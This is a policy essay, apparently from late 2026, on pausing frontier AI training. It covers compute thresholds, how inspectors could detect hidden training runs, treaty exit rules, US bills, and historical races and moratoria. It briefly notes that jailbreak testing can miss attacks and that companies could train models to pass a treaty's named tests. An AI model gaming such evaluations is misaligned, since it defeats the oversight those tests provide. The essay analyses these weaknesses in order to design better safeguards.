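For the pause button, Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts lower the limit whenever a model matched an earlier one's performance with less computing power, rather than ban research as MIRI would. Researchers could continue their work, but the limit would keep falling, and inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters.

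### What inspectors could find

The supply of AI chips is easy to monitor because few companies are involved. According to MIRI's draft, Nvidia designs most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine that the process requires, and two or three companies supply most of the special memory the chips use.

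Chips that have already been sold are harder to find. The table combines the draft's judgments about data centres of different sizes with the time each would need for a training run if its H100s ran at half their top speed.

| H100 chips | How easy to find | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^25 | Time for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
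| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |
| 100 | Difficult | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years |
| 16 | Very difficult | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years |

A secret run of 10^26 operations would need a data centre that intelligence services could probably find. A run just over the treaty's own limit might need only a hundred chips in an ordinary building. The treaty would be good at stopping large violations but not small ones, which is tolerable as long as those are not dangerous.

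The number of chips is also growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate, the past year's sales would make up about 60 percent of all the AI computing power ever sold. A register that covered only new chips would soon include most of the world's supply. But the older, unregistered chips would still matter, because a hidden project needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the total they make up.

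Existing chip controls have not inspired much confidence. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about allegations that the company Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Huang denied knowing of any diversion, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A treaty would give inspectors much better access than American export officials have now, at least in the countries that signed it.

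Existing models can now help with AI research, which makes a pause harder to enforce. This hardly seemed a danger when MIRI's researchers wrote their draft, but they warned that if it became one, inspectors would have to check what people used finished models for as well as whether anyone was training new ones. They thought this might be impossible. Now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, inspectors would have to tell a customer's programming from forbidden research, and the two can look very similar.

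Progress in algorithms is also hard to check because inspectors enforcing a ban on research would need to see developers' secrets, and half of those inspectors might work for a rival government. Anthropic, for example, redacted much of the evidence in METR's October assessment, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Even METR and Anthropic researchers who had seen all the evidence were unsure how to interpret some of it.

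### Frontier models that needed less computing power

In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many took "considerably less", according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Outsiders had generally assumed higher figures.

Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOPs, so laws that apply only above that threshold would not cover them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that such a threshold would by itself have missed the Hugging Face incident, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's AI law, SB 53, but since June it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider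 what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

MIRI's proposed limit is a hundred times lower than 10^26 operations, so the models Kaplan described could still have been far above it. The disclosure matters more for finding secret projects. To train a dangerous model in four months, a country would need about 10,000 H100s if the model takes 10^26 operations, but only about 1,000 if it takes 10^25, and inspectors might well miss that few.

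backslashN thought this was especially bad for the AI Futures Project's plan, under which developers would publish their research. The plan assumes that inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to use it. But publication would give a hidden laboratory the methods that let it manage with fewer chips. One reader concluded that such a pause could not last as long as its designers hoped. Another pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than 10^26. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains models more efficiently than its competitors do, so a secret project without its methods would need more chips.

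Some algorithms help only in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. Under a low limit on computing power for training, researchers would get little from such methods and might not discover them. The limit would therefore also slow some progress in algorithms, although many improvements would still work at a small scale.

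Kaplan was discussing a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Pachocki had proposed it as one basis for common limits among companies. A limit on loss would account for better pretraining methods, which a count of operations misses, but not for anything a model gained from reinforcement learning.

Regulators could also count all the computing power a company spends on improving AI, whether in one large run or thousands of experiments. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job on their computers and that an independent auditor check the logs. They admit that a basic version could not verify a slowdown if companies tried hard to cheat, but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that is a share of all computing power, a company with a million H100s could hide the work of 60,000,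 enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in about three weeks. That error would be acceptable if the aim were to slow AI, but not to stop it.

The auditor would also need to know which work counts as improving AI. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest rule would count everything a company does. They propose a narrower rule, so that companies can still use computing power for safety work and for serving customers. In doubtful cases, they would count the work as capability research. Harmless projects would then sometimes lose computing power, which they consider a smaller mistake than letting dangerous ones through.

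### Would it take a surveillance state?

Constantin reports that Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink, told the New York conference that a ban on training would need "an exhaustive surveillance state". That would be a considerable exaggeration if the ban covered only large training runs. Very few people own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips, and governments already watch other dangerous industries closely. According to MIRI's draft, American regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras worldwide. Inspectors in data centres would burden the centres' owners but hardly affect anyone else.

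Hodak's objection is much stronger against a long pause that doesn't restrict research. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, after about two and a half years one H100 could do work that had once needed 16. Within several more years, governments might have to monitor home computers. MIRI's researchers consider that undesirable even if it were possible, and would ban some research partly to avoid it. But governments would then have to track perhaps tens of thousands of scientists, and would have an excuse to question people about what they were reading and writing.

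MIRI's researchers concede that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that an aligned superintelligence might otherwise give one to ten people unrivalled control over everyone else. They suggest international oversight and narrow legal powers as safeguards. This is a fair reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon. It will not persuade people who regard AI as an ordinary technology, because they see the surveillance as harmful and don't believe in the danger it is meant to prevent.

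### Deciding that it is safe to resume

A pause could last much longer than necessary if nobody has agreed what would end it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examined the exit rules of eight arms control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement. These rules mostly cover how a dissatisfied country can leave. None of the treaties specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has done its job.

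The study rates possible conditions for relaxing a limit on AI. The two middle columns below give its ratings.

| Condition for raising the limit | How well it tracks the danger | How easily countries can verify it | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date arrives | Low | High | Companies can prepare to race on that date |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Someone could stage incidents to prolong the pause |
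| Countries set up a joint AI project | Medium | High | They may never agree to create it |
| Safety research and society's preparations advance far enough | High | Medium | People have to judge ambiguous evidence |

The last condition comes closest to the purpose of a pause, but someone has to decide when it is met. Countries could ask a council of experts to compare the risk of catastrophe with and without the treaty. They might still reject its answer, since a government worried mainly about unemployment would weigh the evidence differently from one worried about extinction. Countries could also ask the council narrower questions, such as whether researchers can explain everything a model writes in terms of features they understand.

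Tests would be part of the evidence, but they can mislead. In one experiment cited by the study, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Companies that wanted the pause to end would also have a strong incentive to train models to pass whatever test the treaty named.

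MIRI's draft suggests a higher standard: alignment researchers should have a years-long record of success and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Even this would not be proof, since success with weaker systems may not hold for one that could take over, as MIRI itself argues. If governments waited for certainty, they would never end the pause. At some point they would have to decide how much risk to accept, as regulators do before they license a reactor.

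### If the countries cannot agree

A treaty also has to say what happens when its members disagree about whether to end the pause. Under MIRI's draft, the limits stay in force unless both the United States and China agree to a change. Either country could therefore prolong the pause indefinitely, perhaps because it expected to lose the race that followed. The other would have to accept this or withdraw.

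*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming frontier AI development. If the countries could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. But an extension would also require agreement, so a country eager to resume could refuse. Companies that expected the treaty to end would spend the fifth year buying chips and preparing their largest training runs.

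MIRI's rule makes a permanent halt more likely, while a fixed term makes a rush more likely. Countries could reduce both dangers by raising the limit in small steps. They would be more willing to approve a small increase than to end the pause, and they could stop again if the new models behaved badly. Even if the treaty collapsed, the next models would be only slightly beyond those already studied. MIRI's draft would also allow limits on chip production, which would leave fewer spare chips for a sudden race.

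Countries may still insist on a right to leave. The study recommends four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build, so that members could respond if an outsider started building one. But that leaves very little time to save the treaty, and is long enough for 10,000 H100s to complete a run of 10^26 operations. The study would drop the right to withdraw if no country outside the treaty could realistically reach the frontier, which is a good reason to recruit as many members as possible before the pause begins.

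### What Congress could stop

The United States would need its own laws to carry out any treaty. Members of Congress put forward four main proposals in 2026, and none has become law.

| Proposal | What the government could stop | Who would check the models |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence permanently, and other advanced AI development until new rules are in place | A new federal agency |
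| MONITOR Act | Release of any advanced model without approval | Independent organisations |
| FRONTIER Act | Models it considers dangerous, though without binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Dangerous models, growth in capability above a set rate, and fully automated AI research | Government evaluators inside companies |

Only the first would impose a pause directly. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary of their bill, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes AI that merely matches people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that this covers models already on sale. That reading would be much broader than the usual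 meaning of "superintelligence", and companies would certainly fight it in court.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported in September that the bill faced long odds in a Republican Congress. Democrats will take control in January 2027, which should help, but Congress would have to start again on any bill it had not passed by then, and President Trump could veto the Sanders bill.

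The other three proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as putting the Trump administration's current practice into law. But a rule about releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from inside OpenAI. The SAFE AI Act would go further by having government evaluators test models before a company used them internally.

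In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups asked the Senate for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. All three Commerce Department proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, but Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not meet the demand for binding standards.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, and the only one that would let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, officials could not set a pace until the middle of 2028, although they could issue emergency orders almost immediately to halt a company. If the AI Futures Project is roughly right that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, the emergency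 orders would matter more than the speed limits, and officials would have to decide when to use them before most of the new testing system existed.

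## How earlier races and moratoria were judged afterwards

People have raced to build dangerous things and held back from building useful ones, and in some cases later generations have had decades to decide which choices they regret. The famous cases are a biased sample, because historians write more about races that seemed to end in war than about the race to the Moon, and hardly anyone writes about a restriction that quietly worked. But these cases do show how people come to judge a race or a restriction, and what changes their judgment.

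### The Anglo-German naval race

In 1898 and 1900 Germany passed laws to build a large battle fleet. Bönker (2015) explains in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* that Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted two large warships for every three that Britain had, enough to have a real chance in a defensive war. Tirpitz hoped the fleet would make Britain accept Germany as an equal.

At first Britain worried more about France and Russia than about Germany. In December 1907 the Admiralty proposed building fewer battleships. Then Germany raised its building rate to four large ships a year, and by December 1908 the Admiralty was asking for at least six more. Bad information made the race worse. Britain's naval attaché in Berlin, for example, sent word in autumn 1908 of an extra German battleship under construction, when a shipbuilder had only asked for an early contract to avoid laying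 off workers.

According to Bönker, clear-headed observers in Britain and Germany saw almost at once that Britain would win the naval race. Britain could raise taxes to pay for ships more easily than Germany could. A growing number of German critics, some of them in the government, said the fleet was turning Britain into an enemy and taking money from the army. Tirpitz replied, among other things, that Germany had already invested too much to stop. By 1914 Britain had 45 modern battleships and battlecruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26.

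The two governments did discuss a limit. In 1912 Germany offered to accept British superiority at sea if Britain promised to stay neutral in any war that Germany had not started. Britain was already ahead and saw little to gain. Tirpitz could block any agreement on the German side, and Bönker thinks the talks had no chance of success.

After the First World War, many people saw the Anglo-German naval race as the first step towards the war. Bönker argues that the race left both countries distrustful and that Germany's defeat in it added to the panic that made German leaders willing to gamble in July 1914, but that it did not cause the decision for war. Some later writers treated the race as an example of the folly of militarism, while others blamed Germany's ambitions. More recently, many historians of the Royal Navy have argued that the race mattered much less to British policy than people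 used to think. Defence-in-Depth's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (2016) defends the older view that it was "a genuine contest". Historians still disagree about the race's importance a century later, so a quick or unanimous verdict on AI is unlikely.

The naval race between Germany and Britain suggests that the same race can be a folly for one side and reasonable for the other. Germany's part comes close to folly in Tuchman's sense, and would even if the war had never happened. Well-informed Germans gave good reasons at the time for thinking the policy was failing, and Germany could have stopped by itself and been better off. Britain's part is harder to criticise, because Britain won the race and, by 1900, imported more than half its food, so losing control of the sea could have meant hunger.

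This supports Katja Grace's warning that a country can be in a race without a good reason to run it. However, a German minister who wanted to stop in 1909 knew roughly what the British fleet could do to Germany, while an American official today has a much vaguer idea of what a Chinese superintelligence could do.

### The nuclear arms race

The United States and the Soviet Union had better warning. In June 1945, before the first atomic bomb test, scientists on the American project wrote the Franck Report, which predicted an arms race unless countries agreed on international control. The United States proposed such control in the Baruch Plan of 1946, offering to give up its bombs once inspections were in place, but the Soviet government wanted it to disarm first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

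*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) reports that the world's nuclear stockpile reached about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and fell to about 12,187 by the start of 2026. Most of the reduction came in the 1990s, after the Cold War, though officials often credit arms control agreements. Reductions have slowed since, and the number of warheads available for military use is rising again. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that all nine nuclear-armed states continued to modernise their arsenals in 2025.

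Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) sets a series of "disturbing close calls" against the common view, held especially in countries with nuclear weapons, that deterrence has proved itself because fear of retaliation prevented their use. There have been at least 13 such close calls since 1962, according to the University of Bristol's *Report reveals 13 ‘disturbing’ nuclear near-misses*.

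One of the worst nuclear close calls happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) explains that the Soviet Union had sent four submarines to the Atlantic with authority to launch a nuclear attack without orders from central command. American ships dropped warning charges near one of them, and its captain reportedly prepared to fire a nuclear torpedo before another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, dissuaded him.

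Chatham House, a research institute in London, has studied three later scares to see how people make such decisions under uncertainty. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Two months later some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, was cover for a real attack. In 1995 Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile.

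Eight decades without nuclear war are weak evidence of how likely one was. If the risk had been 1 percent a year since 1949, the chance of avoiding war for the next 77 years would have been about 46 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it would have been about 93 percent. Survival roughly doubles the odds of the lower figure relative to the higher one, but is compatible with either. The near-accidents are more informative. Somebody stopped the danger every time, but in at least two cases that seems to have depended on one man's judgement.

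Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, said in the documentary *The Fog of War* (2003) that luck had prevented nuclear war. In 2007, former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, former defence secretary William Perry and former senator Sam Nunn wrote that nuclear weapons had been essential to security during the Cold War, but that relying on them was becoming more dangerous. They wanted to work towards abolishing them.

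Even someone who thinks deterrence kept the peace can think the race went much too far. Kristensen and colleagues note that apart from the United States and Russia, no nuclear-armed country currently sees a need for more than a few hundred warheads. If a few hundred are enough to deter an attack, most of the 70,300 warheads added expense and opportunities for accidents without adding much safety. Even the argument that each superpower needed enough weapons to retaliate after a surprise attack hardly explains tens of thousands of them.

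The nuclear race is the only one of these cases that might have ended civilisation, so it is the closest comparison with AI. But the defence of that race does not apply well to AI, because deterrence depends on governments that control their own weapons and fear their enemy's. If the main danger is that developers lose control of AI, a second country with its own superintelligence may not deter anything.

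### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread, though they acknowledged that they had no evidence this would happen. Researchers generally complied, although many were competing to make the same discoveries.

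The moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment, but that the riskiest experiments would have to wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the work proved safer than people had feared.

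Berg looked back favourably on these events in a 2008 essay for *Nature*. Researchers had done a great many recombinant DNA experiments without known harm to public health, and Berg thought their openness in 1975 had earned the public's trust. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had also signed the 1974 letter but soon regretted it. By the late 1970s he was saying that the dangers were imaginary and the rules were wasting scientists' time.

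Both men knew by then that the experiments had been safe, which nobody knew in 1974. Given what was known then, a seven-month delay was worth accepting to find out whether a new kind of organism might cause an epidemic. Watson's complaint is stronger against the rules that followed, because they delayed some research for years.

Watson also worried that scientists had frightened the public and invited politicians to interfere. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of local citizens, most of them without scientific training, to study it. After months of hearings, the board recommended that the work go ahead with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed early in 1977. The board was a small-scale version of the citizens' assembly that Landemore and Tang want for AI.

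Asilomar may be too encouraging a model. Governments paid for much of the research and could attach conditions to the money, and no company had hundreds of billions of dollars at stake. Researchers could also test the danger safely by studying how the altered genes behaved in specially bred bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. If MIRI is right, nobody can test superintelligence as safely.

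### The pause on gain-of-function research

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or contagious. Supporters said the work could help them recognise a coming pandemic, while critics said an accident could start one. Government laboratories had just had several accidents, including one that may have exposed dozens of staff to anthrax.

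Some researchers complained that the pause also stopped ordinary work on vaccines and treatments, and officials soon exempted several projects. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thought the research had done almost nothing to prepare the world for a pandemic, so stopping it had done little harm.

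Covid emerged after the 2014 pause had ended, but judgments of the pause now depend heavily on where people think the virus came from, which nobody has established. People who think it came from a laboratory in Wuhan tend to regret that the restrictions were so weak, while people who think it came from animals are more likely to regret any restriction on studying such viruses. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research.

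The pause also applied only to US government funding, so privately funded researchers and other governments could continue. A similar rule for AI would achieve very little, since private companies pay for most frontier training.

### Golden Rice and German nuclear power

In 2000, researchers announced Golden Rice, which they had genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds or kills many children in poor countries. No country approved the rice for commercial planting until the Philippines did in 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024.

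*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated that the delay in introducing Golden Rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million life-years in India alone over the previous decade. This assumes that the rice was ready and that people would have eaten it. The first version contained too little beta-carotene, and breeders later had trouble producing varieties that yielded as much as ordinary rice, so campaigners and regulators caused only part of the delay. Some of the children who might have benefited could also get vitamin A capsules. But even if opposition caused only a tenth of the estimated loss, 140,000 life-years were lost to guard against a harm for which there was little evidence.

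Grace also cites the American ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria, which lasted from the 1970s until the 2000s although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Regulators feared that a vaccine might itself cause rheumatic fever. No vaccine followed quickly after the ban ended, so nobody can say how many lives an earlier start would have saved.

Germany's decision to close its nuclear power stations is easier to assess, because the stations already existed. Days after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Angela Merkel's government ordered the oldest reactors to shut down for three months, and they never restarted. Parliament then voted to close all the others in stages, and the last three shut in April 2023.

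Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019) that the reactor closures cost about $12 billion a year. Most of this was the cost of roughly 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, because coal-fired power stations replaced much of the lost electricity. The version they published in 2022 gave a lower estimate of 3 to 8 billion euros a year. They concluded that the closures were worthwhile only if the risk or cost of a nuclear accident was greatly exaggerated.

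By the time the last reactors closed, polls showed that most Germans disagreed with the decision. Merkel has continued to defend it, and supporters can argue that a serious accident in such a crowded country would have been terrible, even if unlikely. But the case against the closures does not depend on hindsight, because people already knew in 2011 that coal smoke kills and that German reactors had run for decades without a disaster.

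Germany's nuclear moratorium is the best historical support for Bostrom's fear that a temporary pause could become permanent. The comparison is imperfect because the German government shut down reactors whose safety record it knew, while a pause on frontier training would stop only models whose behaviour nobody can yet observe.

### When people regret holding back

The four restraints differed a good deal in how long they lasted and in whether anyone had planned an end to them.

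| Restraint | How long it lasted | What would end it | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | 7 months | A conference that scientists had already planned | Mostly favourable, with some regret about later rules |
| Gain-of-function funding pause | 3 years | A new system for reviewing proposals | Divided, and dependent on where Covid came from |
| Delays to Golden Rice | More than 20 years | Separate approval in each country | Unfavourable among people who have estimated the cost |
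| German nuclear phase-out | Permanent | Nothing short of a new law | Unfavourable in the main cost estimates, though Merkel and others defend it |

People seem to regret a restraint most when it lasts a long time, nobody has agreed what would end it, and good evidence suggests the technology is safe. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the worry that governments planning a pause on AI have paid too little attention to how it would end.

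Comparing regret about races with regret about restraint is harder still, because successful restraint leaves little evidence in its favour. Economists can estimate how many people died because Germany burned more coal, but nobody can count the deaths avoided because a dangerous experiment never took place. Near-accidents provide some evidence, but governments kept many of them secret for decades.

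The famous cases also make restraint look rarer than it is. Grace lists many technologies that people have deliberately slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including human cloning, geoengineering and human genetic modification. Some of these could greatly benefit a country, yet most countries have held back without a treaty. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. These examples count against the claim that competition makes every valuable technology inevitable. But cloning never offered anything like the immediate profits and military advantages that people expect from AI.

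Except for nuclear war, none of these dangers could plausibly have killed everyone. If German officials were too cautious about reactors, they made an expensive mistake that later governments can partly undo, whereas carelessness might have ruined part of a country. Past experience of such mistakes is a poor guide to a choice in which one error could be final, and we cannot use it to determine whether AI is such a choice.

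### The open letter of 2023

People can already look back on one call for restraint in AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023, received 31,810 signatures. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI the same year.

The institute's open letter proposed a public, verifiable six-month pause on training models beyond GPT-4, with governments imposing a moratorium if companies did not act quickly. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that made new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and existing products would stay on sale.

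A footnote listed human cloning and gain-of-function research among the technologies that society had already paused. Gain-of-function research was an odd example, because the US pause on funding it had ended more than five years earlier.

Yudkowsky thought the letter's six-month pause was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt. Timnit Gebru and other researchers said the letter drew attention to science fiction and away from the harm AI was already doing. Altman complained that it lacked technical detail, and said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. If that was true, OpenAI, the company closest to the letter's limit, could have complied for a while with little change to its plans. Most of its rivals were still trying to catch up with GPT-4.

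No company paused. A year later Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, wrote that if anything the companies had sped up (*The Pause Letter*, 2024). But by then President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed a declaration at Bletchley Park, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Aguirre also warned that an AI disaster could do to the industry what the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island did to American nuclear power. On this view, modest restraint early on might spare the industry much harsher limits later.

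The Internet Governance Project's sceptical *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) points out that three years after the letter, people were using AI far more, "yet humans are still around", and American unemployment was only 4.3 percent. The employment figure is fair evidence against anyone who expected AI to remove most jobs by 2026. Humanity's survival is much weaker evidence that the risk of extinction was low, for the same reason that decades without nuclear war are weak evidence that the risk of one was low. The signatories had not predicted extinction within three years, and they were also worried about what later systems might do.

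Nora Belrose raised a better objection in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, and Amodei repeated it in September 2026. They argued that a pause in 2023 would have left alignment researchers with models too weak to learn much from. What researchers have since learned from stronger models supports this argument.

But the signatories wanted time to set up institutions as well as to do alignment research. Amodei and others were still asking for several of those institutions in 2026.

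| What the signatories asked for | Where the United States stood in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside audits of shared safety rules | Leading companies had accepted outside auditors in a voluntary accord |
| A regulator dedicated to AI | Bills in Congress would create one, but none had passed |
| Tracking of large pools of computing power | Biden's order had required some reporting, but Trump revoked it |
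| Liability for harm caused by AI | Congress had passed no general rule |

Governments could probably have slowed AI in 2026 much more easily if they had set up a regulator and learned to track chips while models were still fairly harmless. But a six-month pause might not have produced those institutions. More than three and a half years after the letter, over seven times the length of the pause it proposed, Congress still had not acted. Companies lobbied against rules, and few voters or politicians had yet seen a reason to hurry. These were bigger obstacles than lack of time.

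Some supporters expected little from the six months themselves but hoped that a first pause would make later ones easier, because companies and governments would have practised agreeing on a limit, checking it and lifting it. Asilomar gives this some support, since researchers stopped briefly and then followed rules they had helped to write. But if a pause in 2023 had revealed nothing alarming, it might have made companies less willing to listen in 2026, which is the effect Bostrom fears from pausing too early.

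The laboratories began to listen to calls for slower development after their own systems frightened them. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest endorsed slowing down within nine hours on 12 September 2026. They had rejected a similar request earlier, when they had less evidence of danger and a pause would have taught them less. It would be unfair to call that refusal a folly merely because they later changed their minds. It is easier to blame the companies that admitted the danger in 2023 and then spent years opposing the audits and liability rules that would have prepared them for it.
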